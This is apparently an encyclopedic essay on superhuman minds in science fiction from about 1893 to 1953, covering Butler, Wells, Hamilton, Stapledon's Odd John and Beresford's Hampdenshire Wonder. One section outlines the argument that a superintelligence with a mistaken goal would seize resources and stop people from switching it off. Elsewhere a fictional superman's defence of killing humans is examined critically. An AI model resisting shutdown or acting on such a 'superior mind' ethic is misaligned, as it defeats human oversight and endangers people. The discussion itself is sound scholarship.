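# Superhuman Intelligence in Early Science Fiction and the Fears the Genre Attached to It

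## The ideas that made a superhuman mind imaginable

Superhuman intelligence is mental ability well beyond that of the most gifted people. Science fiction writers have given it to child prodigies, remote descendants of humanity, aliens and machines. People who work on artificial intelligence more often speak of superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Superintelligence is the stricter term. A boy who could out-calculate every living mathematician but could not follow a conversation would have a kind of superhuman intelligence without being a superintelligence.

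The fiction that established the theme dates mostly from about 1900 to 1970, with a few nineteenth-century forerunners. Religious and mythical stories had long included minds greater than any human one, but those minds belonged to gods and angels. The idea of a mind that is more than human without being supernatural turns up in fiction only around 1900.

The idea of a superhuman mind emerged in roughly 1893 to 1911, depending on what one counts. H. G. Wells described a future humanity with an enormous head and a shrunken body in an 1893 essay. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Superman* entry suggests that the hero of Luther Marshall's *Thomas Boobig* (1895), a giant in both body and mind, may be the first benign superman born of human parents. J. D. Beresford's *The Hampdenshire Wonder* (1911), a novel about a boy genius, is the usual candidate for the first fictional treatment of superhuman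 intelligence itself.

### From a chain to a ladder

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang gives an explanation in a Literary Hub essay on Beresford's novel. He starts with the Great Chain of Being, a ranking of everything that exists which Western thinkers had held to since at least Plato. Plants ranked below animals, animals below humans, humans below angels, and angels below God. Only supernatural beings ranked above humans, and the ranks were fixed. Nobody expected plants to eventually turn into animals, or humans into angels.

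By the early nineteenth century Jean-Baptiste Lamarck was arguing that species change, and that organisms grow more complex over time, with humanity at the top. Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* brought evolution to a wide public in 1859. Darwin stressed that evolution branches in many directions and has no goal, but most of his public saw it as a straight line of progress. Chiang thinks that only then could anyone see humanity as "a point on a line that could keep extending".

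The popular version was a misreading of Darwin, and the misreading did the work. Darwin's branching tree permits a cleverer species to appear after ours, but it doesn't promise one, and it gives no reason to call that species the next step. A ladder does both. Early writers about superhumans also had a respectable alternative to Darwin that really was ladder-shaped. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Evolution* entry points out that for most of the nineteenth century Lamarck was the more influential of the two, above all in France, and it traces the seed of Beresford's novel to the French philosopher Henri Bergson, whose theory of "creative evolution" put a vital impulse behind the development of life. On a view like that, a superman might appear because humanity fervently wanted to become something finer. Gizmodo, in an article on the supermen of early science fiction, likewise ties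 many of them to the belief that organisms tend to become more perfect as they evolve. (Friedrich Nietzsche's "overman" looks like the obvious ancestor of all these figures, but The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction judges his direct influence on the genre to be minimal.)

The idea that species change does not fully explain why the superhuman genius appeared when he did. Evolutionary fiction is much older than 1900. Restif de la Bretonne published a French fantasy based on pre-Darwinian ideas of species change in 1781, so the superhuman genius could have appeared a century earlier if those ideas were enough. Chiang's account includes a further stage, which concerns the mind in particular.

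### Putting a number on the mind

Francis Galton, Darwin's half-cousin, was the first to suggest that mental attributes such as intelligence could be quantified. He published *Hereditary Genius* in 1869, and in the 1880s and 1890s he timed people's reactions to gauge their mental ability. *Introduction to New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level* (Minton, 1998) traces his reasoning to British empiricism, the philosophical school that derives knowledge from the senses. Galton took intelligence to be a function of sensory acuity, which he believed was inborn. He concluded that people who could make fine sensory discriminations must be highly intelligent, and that he could therefore measure intelligence by testing the senses in a laboratory.

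Galton had looked to the senses, but the French psychologist Alfred Binet held that the fundamental faculty was judgment, by which he meant good sense, initiative and the ability to adapt to circumstances. He thought the other intellectual faculties mattered little in comparison. In the 1905 test, which Chiang a little loosely calls a questionnaire, Binet and the psychiatrist Théodore Simon set children tasks ranging from simple perceptual and motor skills to problems that needed memory and reasoning. According to New World Encyclopedia's *Alfred Binet*, they then compared each child's score with those of other children of similar age to arrive at a "mental age".

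The test described in Binet (1905), *New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals*, was meant to find out whether a child was normal or "retarded", in the vocabulary of the day, and had nothing to do with genius. DicoPolHiS's *Intelligence test*, an entry in a French dictionary of the political history of health, describes the measurement of intelligence as both political and scientific from the outset. Although the scale was made to identify the children at the bottom, it also ranks everyone else, and it is easy to wonder how far up it goes.

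Chiang claims only that the modern notion of intelligence was gaining currency at about the time Beresford was writing, and that one can see how it converged with the idea of the superhuman. He shows that Beresford knew of Galton, whom Beresford mentioned in a 1915 study of Wells, four years after the novel, but he offers no evidence that Beresford had read Binet. The essay is best read as an account of the ideas that had to be circulating before such a story could make sense to its readers. The encyclopedia suggests a debt to Bergson, which would be a more direct influence and is compatible with Chiang's explanation.

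### One quantity on one scale

The Chain, the evolutionary ladder and the test score all rest on the assumption that intelligence is a single quantity, so every mind has a place on one line. The Chain gave only a ranking. Evolution added movement along the line, and the tests added numbers, which made the distances between minds look measurable. A writer who accepts all this hardly has to invent the superhuman mind, because he can imagine one as far above a genius as the genius is above an ordinary man, or ten times as far.

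According to Chiang, who does not name them, some cognitive scientists find the word "intelligence" of little use. They prefer to speak of particular capacities, such as executive function (planning and controlling what one does), attentional control (keeping one's attention where one wants it) and theory of mind (working out what other people believe and intend). If "intelligence" is a loose label for a bundle of such capacities, then a mind could have far better attentional control than any human being and a poor grasp of what anyone else was thinking. Whether it was more intelligent than a person would depend on which capacity was being compared. Chiang suspects that the word may eventually be abandoned, as phlogiston was, the substance that chemists once believed burning things gave off, but he goes on using it until somebody supplies a more precise vocabulary. Binet may also have had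 doubts, since he described his scale as a classification, according to New World Encyclopedia.

The objection weakens the idea of a superhuman mind less than one might expect. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence needs no common unit, because it requires an intellect to be far ahead in nearly every domain, and one can check each domain separately. But the objection does undermine the expectation that a mind far ahead in one domain will therefore be far ahead in the others. A prodigy who masters mathematics in the nursery and therefore understands politics, finance and human emotion by the age of ten depends on the assumption that intelligence is a single scale.

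### Butler's machines

So far this explains the superhuman person. The superior machine has a separate and older pedigree, and it owes nothing to Galton or Binet.

On 13 June 1863, less than four years after the *Origin*, The Press in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius". The writer was Samuel Butler, an Englishman then living in the back country of Canterbury province. Butler asked readers to treat machinery as a new kingdom of life. He wrote that plants had developed out of the mineral world, animals had followed plants, and now a "mechanical kingdom" had appeared. It had advanced from the lever to the engines of the *Great Eastern*, the giant steamship of the day, much faster than animals and plants had progressed.

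Butler then applies Darwin's theory to machines. He argues that usefulness to people shapes machines as natural selection shapes living things. Some machines have rudimentary organs, useless parts that show their descent from an earlier type. Some lineages shrink as they advance, and the watch, a small descendant of the cumbersome clocks of the thirteenth century, might one day drive the clock to extinction. Butler then asks what creature will succeed humanity as master of the earth, and answers that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". Every day, he writes, people give machines more power and more ability to regulate themselves, and this self-regulation will be to machines what intellect has been to the human race.

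Butler expects machines to domesticate people. Humans will stand to machines as horses and dogs now stand to humans, and will probably be better off for it, because the machines will need them as stokers, physicians and midwives. That need is the only real protection people have in Butler's scheme, and it lasts only until machines can reproduce by themselves. He notes that machinery already helps to make machinery, which faintly anticipates the argument that the statistician I. J. Good made a century later. He also observes that more people every day spend their lives tending machines. Butler ends the letter by calling for war to the death against every machine, and adds that if anyone says this is impossible, their answer proves that the servitude has begun.

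Butler's argument is weakest in its step from usefulness to mastery. Farmers who breed for docility get docile cattle, and by the same logic, selecting machines for service ought to produce serviceable machines. Butler's answer is that the machines never have to rebel, because people come to depend on them too much to give them up. Intelligence plays little part in this argument. Butler describes the machines as superior in power and self-control and free of envy, greed and bad conscience, but he never claims that they would out-think anybody. The letter is therefore not quite a counterexample to the date of 1900. It does contain the idea that human technology is producing humanity's evolutionary heirs, and Rekveld, in *darwin among the machines*, knows of no earlier text that does.

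Butler rewrote and enlarged the piece for a London paper in 1865, and again for *Erewhon* (1872), his satire about an imaginary country. He published the book anonymously, and some reviewers read the chapters on machines as an attempt to make Darwin's theory look ridiculous. This upset Butler, who wrote to Darwin on 11 May 1872 that the idea that machines are about to supplant the human race was an "obviously absurd theory", which he had first worked up "for mere fun". He explained that he wanted the novel to show how easily a little ingenuity and distortion can make an absurd proposition plausible. His real target was Joseph Butler's *The Analogy of Religion* (1736), which argues from the course of nature to the truths of religion. He had kept quiet about the target partly because he thought the book was already as unorthodox as it could be.

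Butler had every reason to be soothing in this letter, since he was writing to the man whom reviewers said he had mocked, but he said much the same in public that summer. In the second preface to *Erewhon*, he described the chapters as an example of "the specious misuse of analogy" and declined to name the book he had in mind. The original letter, in which he regrets that a fertile union between two steam engines still seems remote, does not read like a sober forecast either. Butler did later recall, in a preface of 1901, a second newspaper article, by then lost to him, that had treated machines from a different point of view and eventually led him to a theory he did believe, the one in his *Life and Habit* (1877). But by his own account, the prophecy that machines would replace us was a joke about bad reasoning. He had made the joke plausible, and later writers took up the plausible part.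 The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction calls the independent evolution of machines "Butlerian" and finds it increasingly popular in fiction as real computers have improved.

### Scientific romance and the pulps

Two publishing traditions carried these ideas to readers. Scientific romance is the usual name for British speculative fiction before the end of the Second World War. Wells's early novels were its model, and Olaf Stapledon was among his chief successors. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Scientific Romance* entry lists typical features rather than giving a strict definition. These include long evolutionary perspectives, brooding narrators and little confidence that *Homo sapiens* is fit for the future. In a 1985 book, the critic Brian Stableford argued for treating scientific romance as a separate tradition. According to Hughes's review, Stableford's thesis is that British speculative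 fiction developed essentially independently of its American counterpart until about 1950.

The American counterpart grew up in the pulp magazines, named after the cheap wood-pulp paper that Frank Munsey began using for his all-fiction magazine *The Argosy* in 1896. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Pulp* entry describes their stories as full of action and heroism, and almost always ending happily. Science fiction got its own magazine in April 1926, when Hugo Gernsback launched *Amazing Stories*. Gernsback used better paper at first, so the first true science fiction pulp was *Astounding*, in January 1930. The British and American traditions were never fully separate. General-fiction pulps had run scientific romances for years before *Amazing Stories* and had helped make Wells popular in America. In his first issue, Gernsback named Wells, Jules Verne and Edgar Allan Poe as his three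 models for the kind of story he wanted, in an editorial reproduced in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Definitions of SF* entry.

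## Evolved minds that have outgrown human feeling

Many of the earliest superhuman minds in fiction were imagined as humans who had evolved further. Writers reasoned that the brain would keep growing because people live by their wits, while the body would shrink as tools and chemistry took over its work. Feeling would shrink too, because it belonged to the body or to the animal past. The resulting minds see people as people see animals, whether as pets, livestock or vermin.

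### Wells's big heads

H. G. Wells set out most of this in "The Man of the Year Million", his 1893 essay on future humanity, which he later reworked as *Of a Book Unwritten* (1897). The essay is largely a joke. Wells pretends to summarise a treatise by Professor Holzkopf, whose name is German for "blockhead". The Professor reasons that man is the creature of the brain, just as a bird is the creature of the wing. He argues that modern life selects against muscle, because a man who spends his time on athletics does badly in examinations and business, and so never marries. He adds that tools are replacing organs, and that a knife and fork already do some of the work of jaws. His best evidence is *Chondracanthus*, a parasitic crustacean whose gut has shrunk to a solid cord because the animal absorbs food from the fluid it swims in. He sees no reason why people shouldn't go the same way, and he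 pictures them with enormous brains and shrivelled legs, plunging into a marble basin of nutritive liquid to dine. Only their hands get stronger, because the brain needs them.

The Professor gives little argument that feeling will disappear. He refers readers to the philosopher Herbert Spencer's *The Data of Ethics* and asserts that intellectual co-operation will replace "the irrational fellowship of man". By the end, his "great unemotional intelligences" live deep underground as the planet cools, and they threaten nobody because they have the earth to themselves.

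In *The War of the Worlds* (1898), Wells turned the creatures of his comic 1893 essay into predators on humans. Butler's machines had gone from joke to warning in much the same way. Wells's Martians are heads about four feet across, with sixteen tentacles, arranged in two bunches, that serve as hands. They have no stomachs and inject themselves with the blood of living creatures, preferably human. They never sleep, and they reproduce by budding. The narrator thinks they may descend from beings like ourselves and cites the essay in support. He complains of its "foolish, facetious tone" but grants that a joke can contain truth.

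Wells explains the Martians' coldness by their anatomy. Digestion affects human moods, so an animal without a gut escapes those moods, and an animal without sex escapes the passions that go with it. The narrator concludes that a brain without a body would become "a mere selfish intelligence". But the novel opens with a different explanation. The narrator asks readers not to judge the Martians too harshly, given what European settlers had done to the Tasmanians, whom Wells believed to be extinct. The settlers had ordinary human bodies and emotions. On this account, the Martians kill people because they are stronger and want the planet, which they could do without having lost any feelings.

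*The First Men in the Moon* (Wells, 1901) brings back the big head, but evolution plays little part in explaining it. The moon people, or Selenites, are a single species with hundreds of specialised forms. Teachers and surgeons rear a future mathematician so that the mathematical parts of his brain grow and the rest of him withers, until his deepest emotion is a new computation. Selenites have no bony skull to limit the brain's growth, and their ruler, the Grand Lunar, has the largest brain of all. Attendants spray it with coolant and prop it up. Cavor, the scientist who visits from Earth, finds the sight both "great" and "pitiful".

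The Grand Lunar is curious rather than cruel, and is astonished to hear that the Earth has no single ruler. The Selenites' treatment of one another is more disturbing. When they have no work for a labourer, they drug him and leave him among the mushrooms until they need him again. Cavor finds the sight unpleasant, but decides that this is kinder than turning a man out of a factory to starve. Wells seems to have had English employers in mind here at least as much as the future of the brain.

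In a Literary Hub essay, Ted Chiang suggests that Wells may have originated the idea of evolution pushing humanity towards a giant brain. He points out its premise, that mental and physical ability are opposed. Comic books later turned this premise into a moral code in which oversized heads mostly belong to villains, and a hero such as Batman may be brilliant as long as he is also muscular.

### Pollard under the rays

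Pulp stories could compress millions of years of evolution into an evening. In *The Man Who Evolved* (Hamilton, 1931), the biologist John Pollard believes that cosmic rays cause the mutations behind evolution, so he builds a chamber that concentrates them and invites two college friends to work the switch. Fifteen minutes inside should equal roughly fifty million years of evolution. He says he will travel through the stages of future man, pick the best one, and then bring the rest of humanity up to it.

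| Exposure | Years ahead | Body | Mind and aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50 million | Taller, broader, godlike | Could solve in minutes the problems that took him years; talks of what he could do for mankind, but wants to see more |
| Second | 100 million | Shrivelled, with a bald head eighteen inches from brow to back | Dismisses friendship as irrational; threatens to kill his friends unless they continue |
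| Third | 150 million | A head a yard across, on tiny legs | Plans to master the planet and use it as a laboratory; controls his friends' movements with a look |
| Fourth | 200 million | A grey, wrinkled head-shape on two tentacles | Communicates by thought; no longer has any wish to rule |
| Fifth | 250 million | A limbless brain four feet across | Feeds on pure energy; has lost love, friendship, ambition and pride, and keeps only curiosity |
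| Sixth | 300 million, by the same reckoning | A quivering mass of protoplasm | None |

It would be easy to remember this as the story of a mind that gets colder and therefore more dangerous. The order of events is against that reading. Pollard is dangerous at the second and third stages, and at both he is full of feeling. His eyes blaze with anger when his friends object. The narrator hears pride in his piping voice. Pollard claims to be past mirth, yet he makes a lump of gold in a mortar to show off. He tells his friends that he is as far ahead of them as they are ahead of "the beasts that perish", a phrase from the Psalms that Wells had used of the Martians on his first page. So far he has lost only the kindly emotions. When the ambition goes too, so does the threat, and the creature assures his friends that it would no more want to rule them than they would want to rule an anthill. (Chiang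 writes that Pollard devolves before he can act on his plan of conquest, but Pollard has given up the plan two exposures earlier.)

The last exposure produces the jelly from which life began. One friend goes mad and wrecks the laboratory, which burns down. The narrator is left fearing that life evolves for hundreds of millions of years only to return to where it started, and then perhaps repeats the cycle. Isaac Asimov said this was the first science fiction short story to stay in his mind permanently, according to *Radium-Age Supermen* (Glenn, 2010).

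### A handsome supermind and a row of brains

John Taine's *Seeds of Life* appeared in *Amazing Stories Quarterly* in the same year. Taine was the pen name of Eric Temple Bell, a mathematician at the California Institute of Technology. In Glenn's summary, a wretched laboratory technician named Neils Bork tries to kill himself with X-rays and instead becomes a supermind with a strikingly handsome body. He renames himself De Soto and invents devices that transmit power without wires. He secretly plans to use them to expose humanity to "dysgenic" rays that would make unborn children devolve.

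De Soto has kept his body, and improved it, and he is at least as ruthless as the shrivelled Pollard. Taine therefore can't blame the cruelty on a missing stomach. He still ties it to intelligence, because De Soto repents only after his own evolution has gone into reverse. (His reptilian offspring then kill him.)

Olaf Stapledon took the idea of a bodiless brain especially seriously. His *Last and First Men* (1930) is an imaginary history of humanity that covers some two billion years and eighteen human species. The Third Men, expert breeders and shapers of living things, set out to make a being that is as nearly as possible all brain. They suppress the growth of an embryo's body and the lower parts of its brain, and stimulate the rest. The result is a brain twelve feet across, housed in a tower. Like Wells's Professor, Stapledon keeps the hands, which along with the arms are the only parts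 left at their natural size.

More of these Great Brains follow, and they become the Fourth Men. Curiosity is almost their only motive. They come to rule their makers and devote themselves to science for ages until they get stuck. They can study what other creatures care about, but they cannot feel the worth of anything themselves, because their makers left out the bodies and instincts through which people come to value things. A still larger brain would have the same flaw, so the Great Brains design a new species to succeed them, the Fifth Men, with complete bodies and human emotions as well as superior intellects. Hamilton's story presents the loss of feeling as progress, while Stapledon treats it as a gap in the mind's understanding that a sufficiently good mind would eventually notice.

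### Should a better mind be a colder one?

The stories offer a few reasons why a growing intellect should lose its feelings. One is that the growing brain takes resources from the rest of the body. This might explain thin legs, but it has no obvious bearing on emotion, which is also the brain's work, so a larger brain could just as well feel more. Wells gives a better reason for the Martians, which is that emotion depends on the body. Hunger, fear and desire do involve the body, and a creature that never ate or mated would presumably lack some of what we feel. But it ought to lose greed and rage along with tenderness. Hamilton's and Taine's stories need a mind that loses its sympathy early and keeps its ambition, and neither writer explains why feelings should disappear in that order.

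A gap in intelligence doesn't determine how the more intelligent side will behave. Pollard regards his friends as he supposes they would regard cavemen, and later worms. Yet people are very attached to dogs, which are far less clever than they are. They also slaughter pigs, even though pigs are clever and people still have all their emotions.

The evolutionary part of the mechanism is weaker, and Wells knew it. His Professor says that evolution is "no mechanical tendency making for perfection", only adaptation to circumstances, for good or evil. He then assumes that the circumstances of late Victorian London, including cabs and competitive examinations, will go on shaping the species for a million years. *Chondracanthus* is also an awkward example for him. If one animal can lose a gut it no longer needs, another could lose its brain, which uses a lot of energy. Wells raised a further objection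 himself in *The Extinction of Man*, the essay printed directly after *Of a Book Unwritten*. He wrote that the fossils never show a really dominant species succeeded by its own descendants. The successor is usually a type of animal that had been rare and unimportant, and his candidates to succeed humans include crabs, octopuses and ants.

Hamilton's version fails for a simpler reason. Radiation causes mutations at random, and natural selection has to sort them over many generations, so a single man cannot evolve this way. Pollard passes through a fixed series of forms, like a tadpole becoming a frog, which only makes sense if the future of the species is already laid down inside him.

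The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Intelligence* entry suggests that the cold supermind perhaps seemed natural to writers and readers because of "a sour-grapes syndrome". In its account, people dislike the thought of a minor place in the evolutionary scheme and, because they picture evolution as a bloody struggle, half expect a race of geniuses to treat them cruelly. The entry offers *Seeds of Life* as a prototype. Glenn quotes the passage and replies "Maybe not" without saying why.

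The suggestion fits Pollard rather well, since his speeches at the second and third stages are just what an insecure person would dread hearing from someone cleverer. It fits the Martians less well, because they never speak to anyone and because Wells's own comparison with Tasmania seems to come more from a bad conscience than from envy. Even if the fear came from resentment, it could still be justified, but the encyclopedia discusses only where it came from.

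### Harm from indifference

People who worry about artificial superintelligence, including the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, have made an argument that sounds like these stories but works differently. Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence could destroy people without hating them, because it might have another use for the matter they are made of. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, reports that nearly all scientifically and philosophically informed accounts of superintelligence reject the idea of a robot uprising and see the danger in indifference rather than malevolence. He attributes the expectation that a machine will spontaneously acquire human traits to a bias, our habit of seeing ourselves in everything.

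The argument begins with a system that has some goal and is extremely good at reaching it. Almost any large goal takes materials, energy and space that people are already using. If the goal includes nothing about human welfare, the system has no reason to leave people their share. It may also have a reason to stop them from interfering, since it can't reach its goal if somebody switches it off.

This argument doesn't depend on evolution, since the machine's goal could come from a programmer's recent mistake. It doesn't depend on lost emotion either, because the machine may never have felt sympathy, and giving it strong feelings about something other than people wouldn't make anyone safer. The objections to Pollard's cosmic rays and the Martians' missing stomachs therefore don't affect the argument.

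It also reverses the comfort that Hamilton offers at the fourth exposure, when Pollard tells his friends they can stop worrying because nobody wants to rule an anthill. People often destroy anthills they have no wish to rule, usually because they are building on the same ground. Wells's Professor had come close to this idea when he predicted the extinction of other species without suggesting that anyone would bear them ill will. Once chemists can make food from rock and sunlight, he says, humanity will no longer need plants and animals, and "where there is no power of resistance and no necessity, there comes extinction".

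The argument holds only if great ability is compatible with nearly any goal, the makers get the goal wrong, and the system is powerful enough to get its way. Stapledon would probably have disputed the first condition, since he thought that a mind unable to value things was missing part of the truth about them. His Great Brains eventually discover this, but only after they have turned their makers into servants.

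## Superhuman children and the fear of being replaced

Wells's Martians came from another planet and Stapledon's Great Brains from the remote future, but other writers imagined the superior mind as a child born to ordinary parents. Parents expect their children to take over from them eventually, so a story about a superhuman child only has to exaggerate an ordinary part of family life.

Baker's (2019) dissertation on British "superchild" stories, *Look Out At Your Children*, traces the figure to Wells's *The Food of the Gods* (1904), in which a special food produces giant children who go to war with the adults tormenting them. Those children stand out chiefly for their size, but later superchildren usually have exceptional minds. Baker finds that in the later stories, younger characters are more powerful than older ones, reversing the normal order of age.

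### A boy without habits

The father in *The Hampdenshire Wonder* (Beresford, 1911) is Ginger Stott, the most famous cricketer in England until an accident ends his bowling. Stott decides to have a son and teach him to bowl even better than he did, convinced that the boy must come to the game without habits. Ellen Mary Jakes, an unmarried woman of forty-two, hears of the plan from Stott's mother and proposes to him in a shed at the cricket ground. He can't think of a reason to refuse. Throughout the pregnancy, both parents concentrate on having a child with no habits.

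The baby, Victor, is born without instinctive habits. He doesn't cry or breathe, and the doctor has to start his heart and lungs by hand. A woman from the village complains that she must teach him to take the bottle, close his hands and even go to sleep. He has an enormous bald head and a stare that hardly anyone can return. The narrator, an unnamed journalist, works out an explanation in the British Museum. He reasons that instinct is inherited habit, that upbringing adds more habits through imitation, and that the two together have held back human evolution. A child with neither would have to reason everything out for himself.

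In his Literary Hub essay, Ted Chiang finds the logic unclear and suspects that Beresford believed in maternal impression, the old medical theory that a pregnant woman's state of mind shapes her child. The theory is bad biology, but it makes Victor a different sort of creature from Hamilton's Pollard, because he lacks something ordinary rather than having had something added.

Stott can't bear his son. One evening the two-year-old sits in Stott's armchair and looks at him. Stott has sworn to lift the boy out but can't make himself do it, and he leaves home the next day. Ellen Mary worships the boy as a god.

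Henry Challis, the local landowner and an anthropologist, lets Victor, aged four and a half, use his library of more than forty thousand books. Victor reads a multivolume dictionary and then, in three weeks, the entire *Encyclopædia Britannica*, which he judges "elementary". He spends about six hours explaining his theory of life to Challis and Challis's secretary. They understand very little of it, and Challis stops wanting to. Before leaving, Victor asks whether there is anyone else of his kind, and Challis tells him there isn't.

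Victor's enemy is the rector, Percy Crashaw, his godfather. Victor had listened to Crashaw's religious instruction for more than an hour and then told him it was not true. Crashaw wants Challis, a magistrate, to help him get the child certified as an idiot and sent to an asylum. When that fails, Crashaw tries to force Victor into the village school, and members of the education committee come to examine him. One of them, a grocer, asks the price of half a stone of sugar and declares the right answer wrong because Victor gives it as a decimal fraction of a shilling.

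Challis warns Victor that a world unable to appreciate him can always resort to physical force. Victor agrees to answer the committee's questions but takes no other precautions. He dies while still a child, and Glenn (2023) notes in *SEMIOPUNK (3)* that Beresford leaves the reader to suspect Crashaw of murdering him.

Nobody in the novel has reason to expect violence from Victor. He is as indifferent to people as any mind in the previous stories, but he wants nothing they have except their books. Crashaw, the rector, fears the example the boy sets, arguing that if a child of four can contradict the Church, farm labourers may start to question their betters too.

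### The end of cricket

Challis fears instead that encouraging Victor would mean the end of research and philosophy. Beresford's narrator compares this to what a cricket writer said when Stott was at his best, that he would have to be barred because his bowling meant "the end of cricket". If nobody can bat against a bowler, he ruins the game even though he hurts no one.

Challis gives his reasons at the end of the book. He says that people enjoy solving problems and that a solved problem no longer interests them. If everything were known, nobody would have any stimulus to act. "Perfect knowledge," he concludes, "implies the peace of death."

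The argument holds only if the supply of problems is finite and curiosity is people's only motive. Neither condition is very plausible. Answers tend to raise new questions, and people would still have needs such as hunger however much they knew. Chiang doesn't believe the claim, doubts that any scientist does, and finds it an odd one for an admirer of scientists to make. Victor is poor evidence for it, since he keeps using the library for nearly three years after dismissing the encyclopaedia.

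A more modest version of the fear is more convincing. Challis loses heart because he knows somebody who could already answer whatever he is working on, even if human knowledge as a whole is incomplete. After the conversation, he makes no progress for months on his own book about the peoples of Melanesia and travels to Rome and China. He fears being replaced as an investigator, and one Victor is enough to cause that fear. Even this version may be too gloomy, since plenty of people enjoy playing cricket badly and kept doing so while Stott was bowling.

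### An earlier ape

The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction describes Frank Challice Constable's *The Curse of Intellect* (1895), in which an ape receives human intelligence, as probably the first science fiction story of any significance about intelligence. It calls Beresford's *The Hampdenshire Wonder* the first of real importance.

The two claims are compatible. Constable's ape overtakes other apes but, on the encyclopedia's description, only reaches the human level, so the reader never has to imagine a thought that no human could have. Constable came first with a story about raising intelligence, but Beresford has the better claim to the first novel about a mind above the human level. Chiang goes further and calls Beresford's book the first novel about superintelligence. That is too generous by Bostrom's definition, because Victor falls short in an important domain, dealing with people. Challis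 says that Victor combines intellectual insight with "absolute spiritual blindness" and sees other people as geese and hens to be scared out of the way.

### Stapledon's reply

*Odd John* (Stapledon, 1935) began as a short unpublished appendix to Stapledon's previous novel, *Last Men in London*, according to *Odd John by Olaf Stapledon* (2023). Its narrator, another journalist, mentions Victor Stott as a real person whose development was pathetically one-sided, and promises a subject who is both more superhuman and "more broadly human".

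John Wainwright begins life much as Victor did. He is born looking unfinished after an eleven-month pregnancy, and he later remembers having to teach himself to breathe by an effort of will. At about five he spends some months on mathematics, confounds two university mathematicians and then drops the subject, saying that he has finished number and wants another game. Challis had thought that running out of problems would end all motive, but John gets bored and moves on to something else.

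Chiang finds it tempting to read the novel as a deliberate response to Beresford's, one that lets John avoid the mistakes that killed Victor. John acts as though he had heard Challis's advice about brute force, which did Victor no good. When a bully attacks him, John learns to fight. After interviewing an industrialist, he decides that money is the best route to independence and power. He commits several burglaries before he is ten, and when a policeman catches him at one, he stabs the man through the heart to keep the authorities from finding out about him.

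He then uses telepathy to look for others of his kind, for whom Stapledon coined the name *Homo superior*. William Stoddard, in Black Gate's *Let’s Found a New Species*, connects them with Hugo de Vries's 1901 mutation theory, which held that a new species appears all at once through a large genetic change. Later biologists mocked this as the "let's found a new species, dear" theory, and Stoddard points out that John tries to do just that. This is difficult because most of the supernormals are too frail or too unbalanced to achieve much. Those who join John settle on a small Pacific island, where, according to Glenn (2016) in *Golden Age Sci-Fi 75 (3)*, they practise telepathy, free love, "intelligent worship" and "individualistic communism".

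The colonists rescue the crew of a boat and then kill them to keep the colony secret. To take the island for themselves, they induce its inhabitants to commit mass suicide. When the great powers discover the colony, six of them send warships. Kratz (2019) recounts in *Odd John by Olaf Stapledon* that John outwits the ships for a time, but the colonists finally destroy themselves rather than go to war. John, who is twenty-three when this happens, had never put the colony's odds of success as high as one in a million.

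### Tigers, apes and sailors

John defends killing the crew in a speech that Transatlantis' *Mutants, Supermen, New Soviet Men, and Homo Superior* quotes at length. He thinks human beings should die rather than kill others "of one's own mental order", but he points out that people kill wolves and tigers so that human life can flourish. He asks whether the narrator, living in a world of great apes who were lovable and clever in their way but brutish, would give up founding a human world to spare them. John admits that the sailors were innocent but says they were dangerous. He adds that his people would wipe out all of *Homo sapiens* if they could, because our species would certainly destroy them if it found them and has little left to contribute.

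The speech depends on the idea that killing is wrong only among equals. If a sailor's life matters because humans are the most intelligent animals, it stops mattering once someone more intelligent arrives, but John's arrival changes nothing if it matters because the sailor has plans and doesn't want to die. It is also hard to see the two species as having fundamentally different kinds of minds when their members can discuss the ethics of killing with each other. But anyone who thinks that people may kill tigers for their own convenience, simply because tigers are less intelligent, has to find another reason why killing sailors is different or reconsider whether killing tigers is acceptable.

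John has better grounds for claiming danger, since the warships do come. That gives him some excuse for killing the sailors, but hardly any for killing the islanders, who were living on land that the colonists wanted. Wells had asked his readers to compare the Martians with the European settlers in Tasmania, and Stapledon puts his heroes in the settlers' position.

That leaves John's belief that his colony is worth more than the lives taken for it. Nobody outside the colony can check this, and John treats doubt as a fault in the doubter. He says his looks are a test of other people, and he calls those who have had time to find him beautiful and still don't "dead inside, and dangerous".

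The narrator passes the test. He answers to the name "Fido", never gives his own, and calls himself John's slave. The killings trouble him, but he decides that beings with superior moral insight must be right. Stoddard suggests that the novel may be excusing murder through a fantasy of superiority, like Raskolnikov's in Dostoyevsky's *Crime and Punishment*. Alternatively, Stoddard suggests, a reader who refuses to accept Fido's conclusion may be rejecting the premise that John really is better than we are at ethics as well as at mathematics.

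The second reading requires a lot of trust. A reader can accept that some being might have better moral insight than any human and still want more evidence that John is such a being than his own word and the devotion of Fido, a man he treats as a pet. Fido isn't a very good judge, either. Stoddard notices that Fido hints at incest between John and his mother but won't describe it, for fear of his reputation, yet he reports the homicides without any such worry.

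Still, readers come to share the admiration for John. They meet him through someone who loves him, and they have been on his side for a hundred pages by the time the deaths mount up. Stoddard found the idea of superhumanity tempting when he first read the book, and thinks it appeals naturally to bright adolescents whose questions get little sympathy at home. He says it looks less benign once readers remember that they belong to the species John would domesticate or exterminate.

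### Slans and other children in hiding

American magazine writers kept the gifted child and made him the victim. A. E. van Vogt's *Slan*, which *Astounding* serialised in 1940, is about a government hunting a telepathic people with tendrils on their heads. The hero, Jommy Cross, is nine years old when the secret police kill his mother. Baker observes that authors who side with their superchildren often use a child's helplessness to win sympathy, and that *Slan* also includes the slow move away from dependence that every adolescent makes. Van Vogt wins readers over to the superior side without argument, by showing them an orphan running for his life. Science fiction fans liked the book so much that they adopted the slogan "Fans are slans".

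Wilmar Shiras's "In Hiding" (*Astounding*, 1948) is a much quieter story about an extremely intelligent boy. Unlike John, who used a knife when threatened with discovery, the boy protects himself by behaving like any other child, until a psychiatrist finds him out and becomes his friend. There are no secret police, and the boy is afraid only of what people might do if they knew. Shiras later built the story into *Children of the Atom* (1953), which The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction praises for its sensitive treatment of children who are mature intellectually but not emotionally.

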